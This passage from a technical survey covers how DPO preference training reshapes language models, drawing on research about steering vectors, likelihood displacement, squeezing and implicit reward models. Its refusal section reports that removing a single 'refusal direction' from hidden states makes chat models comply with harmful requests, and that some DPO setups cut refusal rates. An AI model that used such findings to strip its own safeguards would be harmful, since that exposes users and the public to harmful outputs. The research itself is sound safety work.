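If a steering vector improves a model's answers, its direction is useful, but that doesn't show that DPO uses it. Some useful direction almost certainly exists. Zhang and colleagues consider changing $h$ to $h+\Gamma h$ at one place in the model, where $\Gamma$ is a matrix that starts at zero. If the gradient of a preference score with respect to $\Gamma$ is not zero, then some small rank-one $\Gamma$ raises the score, because a small enough step along the gradient's strongest direction always does. They stress that this does not mean such a change can reproduce a fully trained policy.

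Steering vectors that point in different directions can also produce the same behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained steering vectors for the same task with different random seeds and found that they had low cosine similarity to each other. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors made with seven types of prompt for the same behaviour and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. We therefore cannot infer which direction ordinary DPO takes from the success of BiPO, which trains one vector with the DPO loss. A large angle between a BiPO vector and the mean DPO shift would not by itself refute the steering view either.

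How well one vector works depends on the behaviour. Braun tested steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The vectors often worked on average, but the size of their effect varied between questions, and steering was unreliable for many behaviours. It was more reliable when the hidden-state differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions. If this also holds for DPO, a single direction should approximate its effect best when the training pairs all contrast the same quality.

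Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that poor steering results often come from a poor search. A good vector may work only in a particular layer and at a particular strength, but many studies use the same settings for every behaviour. Searching only the layers where the differences agreed most reduced the number of trials needed to get close to the best result by 39.8% on average. A failed steering experiment therefore cannot prove that no good direction exists.

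But Robertson and colleagues found a difficulty that better search did not remove. For some concepts, different prompts agreed on a direction within one question, but the direction rotated from question to question. Concepts with more rotation tended to have lower steering scores even at the best settings found, with a correlation of −0.46. Rotation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those scores, so it limits steering but is not the main reason some concepts are harder to steer than others.

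*MetaSteer* found a similar pattern in models trained with the DPO loss. Its low-rank changes to the attention matrices can shift each prompt differently. The researchers compared the average shift with a standard steering vector for the same concept, across 150 concepts and six models. The two agreed better for concepts that change a whole answer, such as its language or format, than for those that depend on context, such as developing a discussion or framing an argument. The researchers acknowledge that low agreement with one standard vector does not rule out a different fixed direction. We would still expect this pattern if a single vector worked best for changes that apply everywhere.

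Even when one direction is enough, the right amount of steering can vary within an answer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how an instruction in the prompt changes a model's hidden states while it writes. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt that encouraged flattery strongly changed the hidden states at some tokens and barely affected others. Heyman and Vandeputte then trained steering methods that keep a fixed direction but calculate a separate strength for each token:

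$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z,\qquad \lambda(h)=\max(0,\ w\cdot h+b)$$

The vector $z$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and the trained values $w$ and $b$ determine how far each hidden state moves. These methods outperformed steering with constant strength on three benchmarks. The description "rank one" can be misleading because, although all the shifts in a layer lie along one direction, the method can leave most of an answer alone and shift hidden states where a decision occurs.

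The study examined prompting, but its finding could also apply to DPO, because DPO's gradient is larger at tokens where the model is uncertain. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues applied the idea to preference data. They changed only sparse-autoencoder features that were active at the current token, and chose which ones according to the prompt. This improved MT-Bench scores for two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-8B without changing the weights, so conditional steering can achieve some of what preference training achieves.

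### One refusal direction or several

Refusal is the best-studied case of a behaviour that appears to depend on one direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed this direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the direction was removed from their hidden states, and refused harmless ones when it was added. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

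Later studies confirmed that one direction can control refusal but found that other directions can too, as with the steering vectors from different random seeds. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of directions in which every positive combination also controls refusal. It found sets with up to five independent directions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

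Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied refusals made for different reasons, such as a dangerous request, an ability the model lacks, or a question that is missing information. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles.

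Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. As the strength increased, the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification. Blocking the safety direction left a refusal rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the categories unrelated to safety.

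In a simple model consistent with both results, each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and an individual part of equal length, and the shared part and all the individual parts are at right angles to one another. The directions for any two categories then have a cosine of 0.5, close to the typical values in the study. Adding any of the directions moves the hidden state equally far along the shared part, which would explain the similar refusal rates, while the individual part would explain the different styles. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a comparable structure, in which a core of features is common to many kinds of refusal and other features are specific to a subject or style.

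Refusing a request also differs from recognizing harm. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and that a model may still represent a request as harmful even when an attack gets it to answer. A change along the refusal direction could therefore alter what a model does without altering its assessment of the request. This gives some support to Raina and colleagues' distinction between behaviour and belief, but only for refusal. It does not show that DPO changes refusal alone.

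These studies examined finished chat models, so they cannot separate DPO from the rest of post-training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SFT and, separately, with DPO to refuse harmful requests in various disguises while still answering harmless ones. In each layer, they looked for the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ that best predict the new hidden states from the old:

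$$h_{\text{after}}\approx A\,h_{\text{before}}+b$$

They then computed the singular values of $A-I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The vector $b$ can absorb any shift that is the same for all prompts, much as centring would remove it, so these singular values describe how the shift varies with the hidden state. With enough varied inputs, the 0.01-times-identity update would give $A-I=0.01\,I$, and its two directions would appear equally strong.

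Even by this measure, a few directions accounted for most of the change after both SFT and DPO. The strongest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers. Weaker ones responded to particular disguises, such as a fictional scenario or a role-play request, and influenced the strongest direction in later layers. The safety training had therefore produced several distinct changes that together affected whether the model refused.

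The two training methods differed most at the end of the network. The number of directions needed to account for a given share of the variation fell to one in the final layer after SFT but kept rising after DPO. Pan and colleagues suggest that preference pairs lead to more varied outputs, but their DPO and SFT data also differed, so the loss may not explain the contrast. The variety of disguises in the training data could also have increased the number of directions after both methods. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that DPO generally reduces the final layer to a single adjustment.

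### When one direction is a fair summary

The best evidence for a common shift comes from models trained on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, including ones trained on false facts or bad medical advice. The researchers averaged the change in hidden states over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this average to a fine-tuned model's hidden states made it write text similar to its training data, even in response to unrelated prompts.

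This constant shift appears to come from what the training examples have in common, since mixing unrelated text into the training data largely removed it. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broad chat training. The same caution applies to DPO. If every preferred answer in a dataset is less toxic than the rejected one, training can lower the loss by applying the same shift to every prompt. This works much less well when the dataset rewards accurate answers, working code and good summaries.

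One direction is a fair summary of the average effect of training on a single, narrow trait such as toxicity, where subtracting one probe vector achieved at least half of DPO's reduction. When the preferred behaviour depends on the prompt, when training combines several goals, or when the manner of an answer matters as well as its general type, the mean shift can describe what changed in all the answers but not how the model learned to choose between them.

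## How the update reaches responses outside the training pairs

The DPO loss on a training pair depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities the model gives the two responses, relative to the reference model. Training on the pair also changes the probabilities of other responses because they depend on the same weights. How they change depends on the existing geometry of the model's representations, which includes the unembedding vectors. These vectors can therefore affect the result of DPO even if training leaves them unchanged.

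### How both trained responses can lose probability

Suppose a prompt allows three one-word answers, and a training pair has "No" as the preferred response and "Never" as the rejected one. Each unembedding vector has two entries. The first runs from negative to positive, and the second represents what "No" and "Never" share.

| Answer | Unembedding vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
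|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 60% | 41% |
| "Never" (dispreferred) | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | 10% | 4% |
| "Yes" (not in the pair) | (1, 0) | +0.5 | 30% | 55% |

With the output embeddings frozen, DPO pushes the hidden state along $u_{\text{No}}-u_{\text{Never}}=(1,0)$, and the table shows the effect of moving it by 0.5. "Never" is the more negative of the two words, so the direction from "Never" to "No" also points towards "Yes". The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 6 to almost 10, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

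In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues analyse this kind of likelihood displacement for one-token responses. They prove that the preferred token tends to lose more probability when its unembedding vector aligns more closely with the dispreferred token's. The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose unembedding vectors align with the difference between these two vectors.

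Updates to the output table work against displacement. They raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave that of "Yes" unchanged, so on their own they always make "No" more likely. This effect grows with the squared length of the hidden state. In the example, it would outweigh the effect of updating the hidden state if plain gradient descent trained the table and the hidden state at the same rate.

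DPO can make the preferred response less likely and responses with the opposite meaning more likely. Researchers briefly trained three models to give the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time with one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39%, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" all gained. When the same model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the probability went to other spellings such as "yes".

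A more general condition applies to responses of any length. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to all the weights. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show that one small step of gradient descent changes the preferred response's probability in proportion to

$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

The preferred response loses probability when this quantity is negative, which happens only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the dispreferred response's gradient is longer. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the quantity started positive and later became negative, and the preferred response's probability rose and then fell accordingly.

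Jian and colleagues also state that each step widens the gap between the two raw probabilities. The three-token example contradicts this, since the gap between "No" and "Never" shrinks from 50 to 37 percentage points. A small step does guarantee that the ratio of the two probabilities does not fall.

### Similar pairs and the loss of refusals

For longer responses, *Unintentional Unalignment* derives a similarity score from the hidden states. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the final hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

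$$\text{CHES}=S_w\cdot S_l-\lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The score is an approximation that needs testing, because its derivation treats each hidden state as if training could adjust it directly and replaces a set of coefficients, most of them positive, with 1.

To test this, the researchers selected groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five levels of the score and trained a separate model on each group. The groups ranked exactly as predicted. Preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose, and those in the lowest-scoring group gained probability. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their last hidden states predicted displacement.

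The CHES score depends partly on response length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states of different responses were positive, so a longer dispreferred response tends to raise the score. The researchers therefore used a length-normalized version to select data for their main experiment.

That experiment was meant to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled refusals as better than non-refusals. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs instead lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

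The models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. These pairs resemble "No" against "Never", where lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers the probability of similar ones and makes compliance more likely. But training only on pairs of two harmful answers also reduced refusals, so the problem is not specific to penalizing a refusal.

The drop shows that DPO can undermine the behaviour it is meant to strengthen, but the dataset was unusually one-sided. The researchers do not claim that displacement is usually harmful, and they note that many models improve under DPO. Displacement is likely to be harmful in mathematics, because few responses are correct and the probability they lose almost always goes to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to worsen performance in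 mathematics and reasoning.

### The squeezing effect

Where probability goes depends on the model's existing probabilities as well as on similarity between the responses. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely response mainly raises the probability of whatever output was already most likely.

The effect follows from the softmax gradient, which raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities when training pushes one token down. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training takes one large step, of size 2, against the last:

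| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | +1.40 | 70% | 87% |
| Second | +0.40 | 20% | 9% |
| Third | +0.18 | 9% | 3% |
| Pushed down | −1.98 | 1% | 0.04% |

The probability of the most likely token rises by 17 percentage points. The token that training pushes down had only 1 point to lose, so the other 16 come from two tokens that were not in the training pairs.

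This matters most when the training responses come from people or other models, because the policy often assigns them low probability. On-policy data, sampled from the policy itself, contain fewer improbable tokens. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason on-policy DPO often works better.

Experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 training pairs from each of two datasets. During DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses in a training pair fell, as did those of every tracked rephrasing. Rephrasings of the preferred response fell faster than the preferred response but more slowly than rephrasings of the dispreferred one. The preference therefore carried over to new wording, but only in relative terms.

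Meanwhile, the model's top choices became much more likely. At every position in the preferred response, Ren and Sutherland took the log-probability of the token the model currently ranked first, then added these values up. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, far more than the one or two passes developers commonly use. This shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated. It doesn't show that any particular text became likely, because the top tokens could change between checks and each was predicted from the preceding words of the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

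*Unintentional Unalignment* disputes that squeezing alone explains displacement. Ren and Sutherland analysed squeezing with a fixed hidden state, where the upward push on a one-token preferred response always outweighs the squeeze, so that response can lose probability only if the hidden states also change. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in a real network, where the upward and downward pushes act on many positions at once.

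Squeezing can also happen without displacement. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the product of 11 and 12 and trained it to prefer five correct responses to five incorrect ones. They left the model's most likely response out of both sets. Training made the preferred responses more probable, but it also made the omitted response more probable. A dataset can therefore strengthen a model's existing mistake by leaving it out of the dispreferred responses.

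### Keeping the preferred response likely

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. The method therefore discarded at least 85% of the data, which would be costly if people had labelled it.

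Dissimilar pairs may also help by reducing labelling errors. In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on pairs with less similar responses reached larger margins and won more comparisons in dialogue. They attribute this mainly to people making fewer mistakes when two answers clearly differ.

Their method measures similarity once, before training, so it relies on the similarities staying stable. To check this, they averaged the last layer's hidden states over each response at six points during DPO. When the input was the response without its prompt, the averages changed only slightly, and the similarities between 20 pairs of responses stayed almost constant. When the input included the prompt, the average changed visibly. This small check suggests that DPO can change how a model represents a text as an answer to a question, while its representation of the text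 by itself stays much the same.

Another common remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. This prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering raised refusals further. Jian and colleagues combine SFT with a penalty that applies when the dispreferred response's gradient is longer than the preferred one's. The penalty targets one of the two conditions for displacement.

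Changing the loss can also limit displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty in the original objective with a different measure of drift to derive a loss called SquaredPO. The paper compares the two losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained to summarize Reddit posts. With DPO, 99.99% of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data became even less likely in the second, compared with 10.91% with SquaredPO.

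But preventing the probability of preferred responses from dropping does not always produce a better model. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), plain DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 9.37%. Adding an SFT term lowered it to 4.25%, and Cal-DPO, which adjusts the implicit reward to prevent this drop, scored 4.56%. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that an SFT term largely stopped the drop, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target. It also cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants significantly outperformed plain DPO.

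Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses before DPO. This makes the dispreferred responses no longer improbable, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than one trained only on preferred responses, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. After six, its win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%.

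The downward push may also have benefits that a remedy should preserve. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's gradient into the parts from preferred and dispreferred responses. The dispreferred part had little clear effect on results for data like the training set, but later in training it influenced results on different data. The paper suggests this may be one reason DPO generalizes better than SFT.

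### Why some behaviours are learned faster

The arrangement of a model's hidden states before training also affects how fast it learns. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li gave Llama-2-7B statements and asked whether it would say them. Each behaviour, such as agreeableness, had 500 statements for which the right answer was "Yes" and 500 for which it was "No". Every behaviour used the same two answers, so the behaviours differed in how far apart the two groups of statements lay in the final hidden states.

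The first experiment trained only the output table. At the first step, a statement with the answer "Yes" moves $u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}}$ in the direction of the statement's hidden state, and a statement with the answer "No" moves it in the direction opposite to its own hidden state. Over the whole dataset, the net change is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, so the model learns nothing at that step if the averages are equal.

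Im and Li prove that after $t$ steps the output table has very probably moved by no more than

$$6\,\beta\,\eta\,t\,D$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $D$ is the distance between the two averages. This is only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that well-separated behaviours are learned quickly. A second theorem does so for the early steps of training, provided that the hidden states within each group vary little.

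When a dataset mixes several behaviours, those with larger differences between group averages improve faster at first. Suppose the difference is $(4,0)$ for one behaviour and $(0,1)$ for another. The first update follows their average, $(2,\,0.5)$. Its dot product with each difference gives the average improvement in the logits, which is 8 for the first behaviour and 0.5 for the second. The first behaviour's difference is four times as large, so its initial improvement is 16 times as large, regardless of which behaviour people consider more important.

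The order of learning was similar when Im and Li trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B, and again with Mistral-7B. DPO also pushed the two groups further apart, which made the training easier to reverse. When they swapped the labels, a model already trained with DPO learned the opposite preferences faster than the original model did. This fits their theory, but both the theory and most of the tests concern yes-or-no answers, where a single direction can separate the two groups, so open-ended responses may behave differently.

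### How implicit and explicit reward models generalize

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model built from the same language model and trained on the same pairs with the same type of loss. They found that the implicit reward depends heavily on the exact words of a response. Rewarding one good answer therefore may not raise others that say the same thing, even if the change spreads through the network's geometry.

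The explicit model multiplies the hidden state at the end of a response, $h_y$, with a trained vector. To see how one training pair affects the reward of a new response $y$, the researchers assumed that the hidden states stay fixed. A small step then changes the explicit reward by

$$\Delta r(y)=\eta\,\sigma(-m)\;h_y\cdot(h_w-h_l)$$

Here $m$ is the margin, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states at the end of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The new response's reward rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with $h_w$ than with $h_l$, and the wording of the responses affects this only through their hidden states.

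For the implicit reward, the researchers compare every position $k$ in the new response with every position $j$ in the two training responses:

$$\Delta r(y)\approx\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,j}\rho_{kj}^{w}\,h_k\cdot h_j^{w}-\sum_{k,j}\rho_{kj}^{l}\,h_k\cdot h_j^{l}\Big]$$

The coefficients $\rho$ depend on the words themselves. If the new response has token $a$ where the model predicts with probabilities $p$, and the training response has token $b$ where it predicts with probabilities $q$, then

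$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-q(a)-p(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

The coefficient is positive if the tokens are identical. If the tokens differ but each would fit well in the other's place, the coefficient is often negative, and similar hidden states then move the new response's reward in the wrong direction.

Suppose the model answers a question with "Yes" (50%), "No" (20%), "Sure" (20%) or "Nope" (10%), and a training pair marks "Yes" as preferred to "No". For "Sure", $\rho$ is −0.36 with "Yes" and −0.06 with "No", a difference of −0.30. For "Nope", the values are −0.26 and 0.04, again a difference of −0.30. Both words lose the same amount, even though "Sure" means the same as the preferred answer. With fixed hidden states, only the unembedding vectors of "Yes" and "No" change, so training cannot favour "Sure" over "Nope".

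Razin and colleagues prove this for unseen tokens, assuming fixed hidden states, one-token responses, a sufficiently small learning rate, and training pairs that both types of reward model can fit perfectly. For pairs of tokens absent from the training responses, the implicit reward model gives both tokens the same reward throughout training, which counts as 50% accuracy. The explicit model can do much better, because it eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that the best separating direction in the training data would rank correctly. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well the hidden states are organized.

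The assumption of fixed hidden states is strong because most of the changes described so far occur in the layers that compute them. If the output table were frozen and the hidden states could move, "Sure" would gain on "Nope" whenever its unembedding vector was more closely aligned with $u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}}$ than the vector for "Nope" was. The theorem therefore identifies a weakness in one part of the update, and only experiments can show how much that weakness matters in full training.

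In a controlled experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained all the weights of four small models to prefer agreement. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, so training had reversed the ranking for almost every paraphrase.

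Larger datasets gave a less extreme result. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics and measured how often each type of reward ranked new pairs correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
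| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, the explicit models were about 6 percentage points better on reworded and translated responses, not 98. The largest gap in the table comes from a second mathematics benchmark, which the researchers count as a change of wording, though it may differ from the training data in other ways. The explicit models lost their advantage when the subject changed. Implicit rewards trained on chat were 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code, and the researchers don't explain why.

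DPO can therefore learn to favour particular wording when the labellers meant to reward quality. If the better answers in a dataset share certain phrases, making those phrases more likely lowers the loss, whether or not the model also learns what made the answers better. A good answer in different words may become only slightly more likely, or even less likely. Wording is a substantial part of what DPO learns, but the results under a change of subject show that it also learns something more general.

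### From ranking responses to writing them

Ranking accuracy is an indirect measure of how a trained policy behaves, because the implicit reward measures how much training changed a response's probability, while the text a model writes depends on the probability itself. In the Mistral model that Liu and colleagues trained, the implicit reward ranked most pairs correctly, but the preferred response was more likely in only about half of them.

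Razin and colleagues demonstrate the gap between recognizing correct answers and writing them with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training, the implicit reward of Pythia-1B distinguished correct from incorrect routes on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit reward model's 98.0%, but the same policy wrote no correct routes. The result is also evidence against the idea that implicit rewards rank poorly because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them.

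An implicit reward can provably separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, this factor is 148. If the model initially found a correct answer once in a billion attempts, it might still need almost seven million attempts after training.

Poor ranking can be equally misleading. A policy with 2% accuracy on paraphrases may still agree with far more than 2% of statements, because it can write one of the four agreeing responses it learned. Ranking errors affect users only if the policy writes a bad paraphrase, or if training has made it less likely to write a good one it would otherwise have written. A direct test would sample responses from the trained policy and judge what they say, regardless of wording. The explicit model's higher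 accuracy is also indirect evidence, because that model writes no responses and can improve them only if developers use it to train a policy or select among its responses.

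## Whether a reward model with reinforcement learning changes the model differently

Reinforcement learning with a reward model often beats DPO on a fixed dataset. One might expect this, because an explicit reward model often ranks new responses to familiar kinds of prompt more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. In theory, though, the extra step gains nothing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model learns only from the preference pairs that DPO would have used directly, and that sampling from the policy adds no human judgements, so going through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot create any.

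### When the two routes share an optimum

Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy if the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum at each step. When the objective includes a reference model, they also assume that the network can represent the best policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, extend the comparison to networks that are too limited, still assuming unlimited data:

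| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy network can express the best policy | Which route does better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | Reinforcement learning, or neither |
| No | Yes | DPO, or neither |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

Researchers tested this with GPT-2 Large, using another model's scores as the true reward. Reinforcement learning did better than online DPO, which trains on newly sampled responses, when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen. Online DPO did better when only the reward model's last layer and output were trained. DPO also did better when both networks were limited, which the researchers attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

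*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example of how a limited policy can mislead DPO. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and assigns them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it cannot make A more likely relative to C without making B, the best response, less likely. Suppose almost all the training pairs compare A with C. People choose A in 73% of these pairs, since $\sigma(2-1)=0.73$, and with $\beta=1$ DPO matches this rate by setting $\theta$ to about 1.

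| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| After reinforcement learning with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In this example, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. An explicit reward model that stores a separate value for each response would learn all three rewards, given enough of the rare comparisons with B. Reinforcement learning would then find the best policy available to a model with one adjustable number. A language model has billions of adjustable weights but far more possible responses than weights, so the same kind of conflict can arise.

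Shi and colleagues also argue that DPO gives the network a harder task than reward modelling does. A reward model only has to score complete responses, whereas a DPO policy has to assign the right value to every token. That value depends on how the reference model would continue the text, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

They make this precise for two-token responses whose reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ training pairs, the error of DPO's implicit reward is proportional to $d/n$, while the error of an explicit reward model can shrink to about $k\log d/n$. They cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. If the reward depends on 5% of 4,096 features, $k\log d/n$ is about 2.4 times smaller than $d/n$, ignoring unknown constants.

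That guarantee requires an estimator that directly limits the number of features, which is generally impractical to compute. For the practical alternative, the guaranteed error falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the same example, this guarantee would be weaker than DPO's beyond about 10,000 pairs, again ignoring constants. The theorem shows that an advantage is possible, but not that ordinary reward models have it. In the GPT-2 experiments, which used 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, explicit reward models learned more from small datasets than DPO did.

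### What a fixed dataset leaves open

Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the DPO loss does not directly constrain the rest. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that minimizes the loss still minimizes it after any change that preserves the probability ratios between the responses in the data.

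Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, all equally likely under the reference model, and the data compare only the first two. If people prefer the first 75% of the time and $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy makes the first answer three times as likely as the second. The probabilities (60%, 20%, 10%, 10%) and (3%, 1%, 1%, 95%) both do this, so their loss is the same even if the fourth answer is terrible. The reinforcement-learning objective would have different values for them because it includes the reward and the drift penalty for every answer the policy might give.

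A reward model must extrapolate to score the third and fourth answers, however, because its training data included no comparisons involving them. Reinforcement learning therefore solves the coverage problem only to the extent that the reward model scores unfamiliar responses accurately. Iterative DPO also extends coverage. After each round of training, the current policy generates new responses, a person or model labels them, and the next round usually uses the latest policy as its reference model. Online DPO does this continuously, generating responses with the latest weights at every step.

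### Training on newly sampled responses

Early studies mostly compared DPO on fixed data with PPO. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning outperformed DPO on safety and programming tasks when the reward signal was perfect. Ivison and colleagues, also in 2024, found that reinforcement learning could beat DPO in the Tulu 2 models if the reward model was good. But such comparisons change both the loss and the source of the responses, so they cannot show which one matters.

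Swamy and colleagues separated the two by using the DPO loss throughout. They first trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with DPO on human-labelled pairs. For the online version, they trained an explicit reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. They kept all other settings the same. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher for datasets of different sizes. An online round also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, without new human labels.

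More training examples do not seem to explain the gain, since nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training added almost nothing. Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model would then learn a fairly simple rule from the data, and training on its scores would restrict the search to policies that are good by some simple rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summary nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

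The hypothesis predicts that the online advantage disappears when judging is no easier than writing, and two experiments were consistent with this. With two-word summaries, online training added at most about one percentage point. It added nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order. A reward model would have to memorize the reference summaries to predict that score, and a model that had memorized them could also write them.

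Both results also have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a dataset can cover a much larger share of them, and fresh samples would add less even if coverage were the cause. A reward model that predicts ROUGE-L scores poorly gives online training little useful feedback. The experiments show that new responses help when a reward model can score them reliably, but not why they help.

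Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared DPO with GRPO while varying how often the model that writes the training responses received the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics, where answers were checked automatically, and on user requests, where an existing reward model scored the responses. Even offline DPO learned from responses that the starting model had written, so it differed from online DPO mainly because those responses grew out of date during training.

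| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
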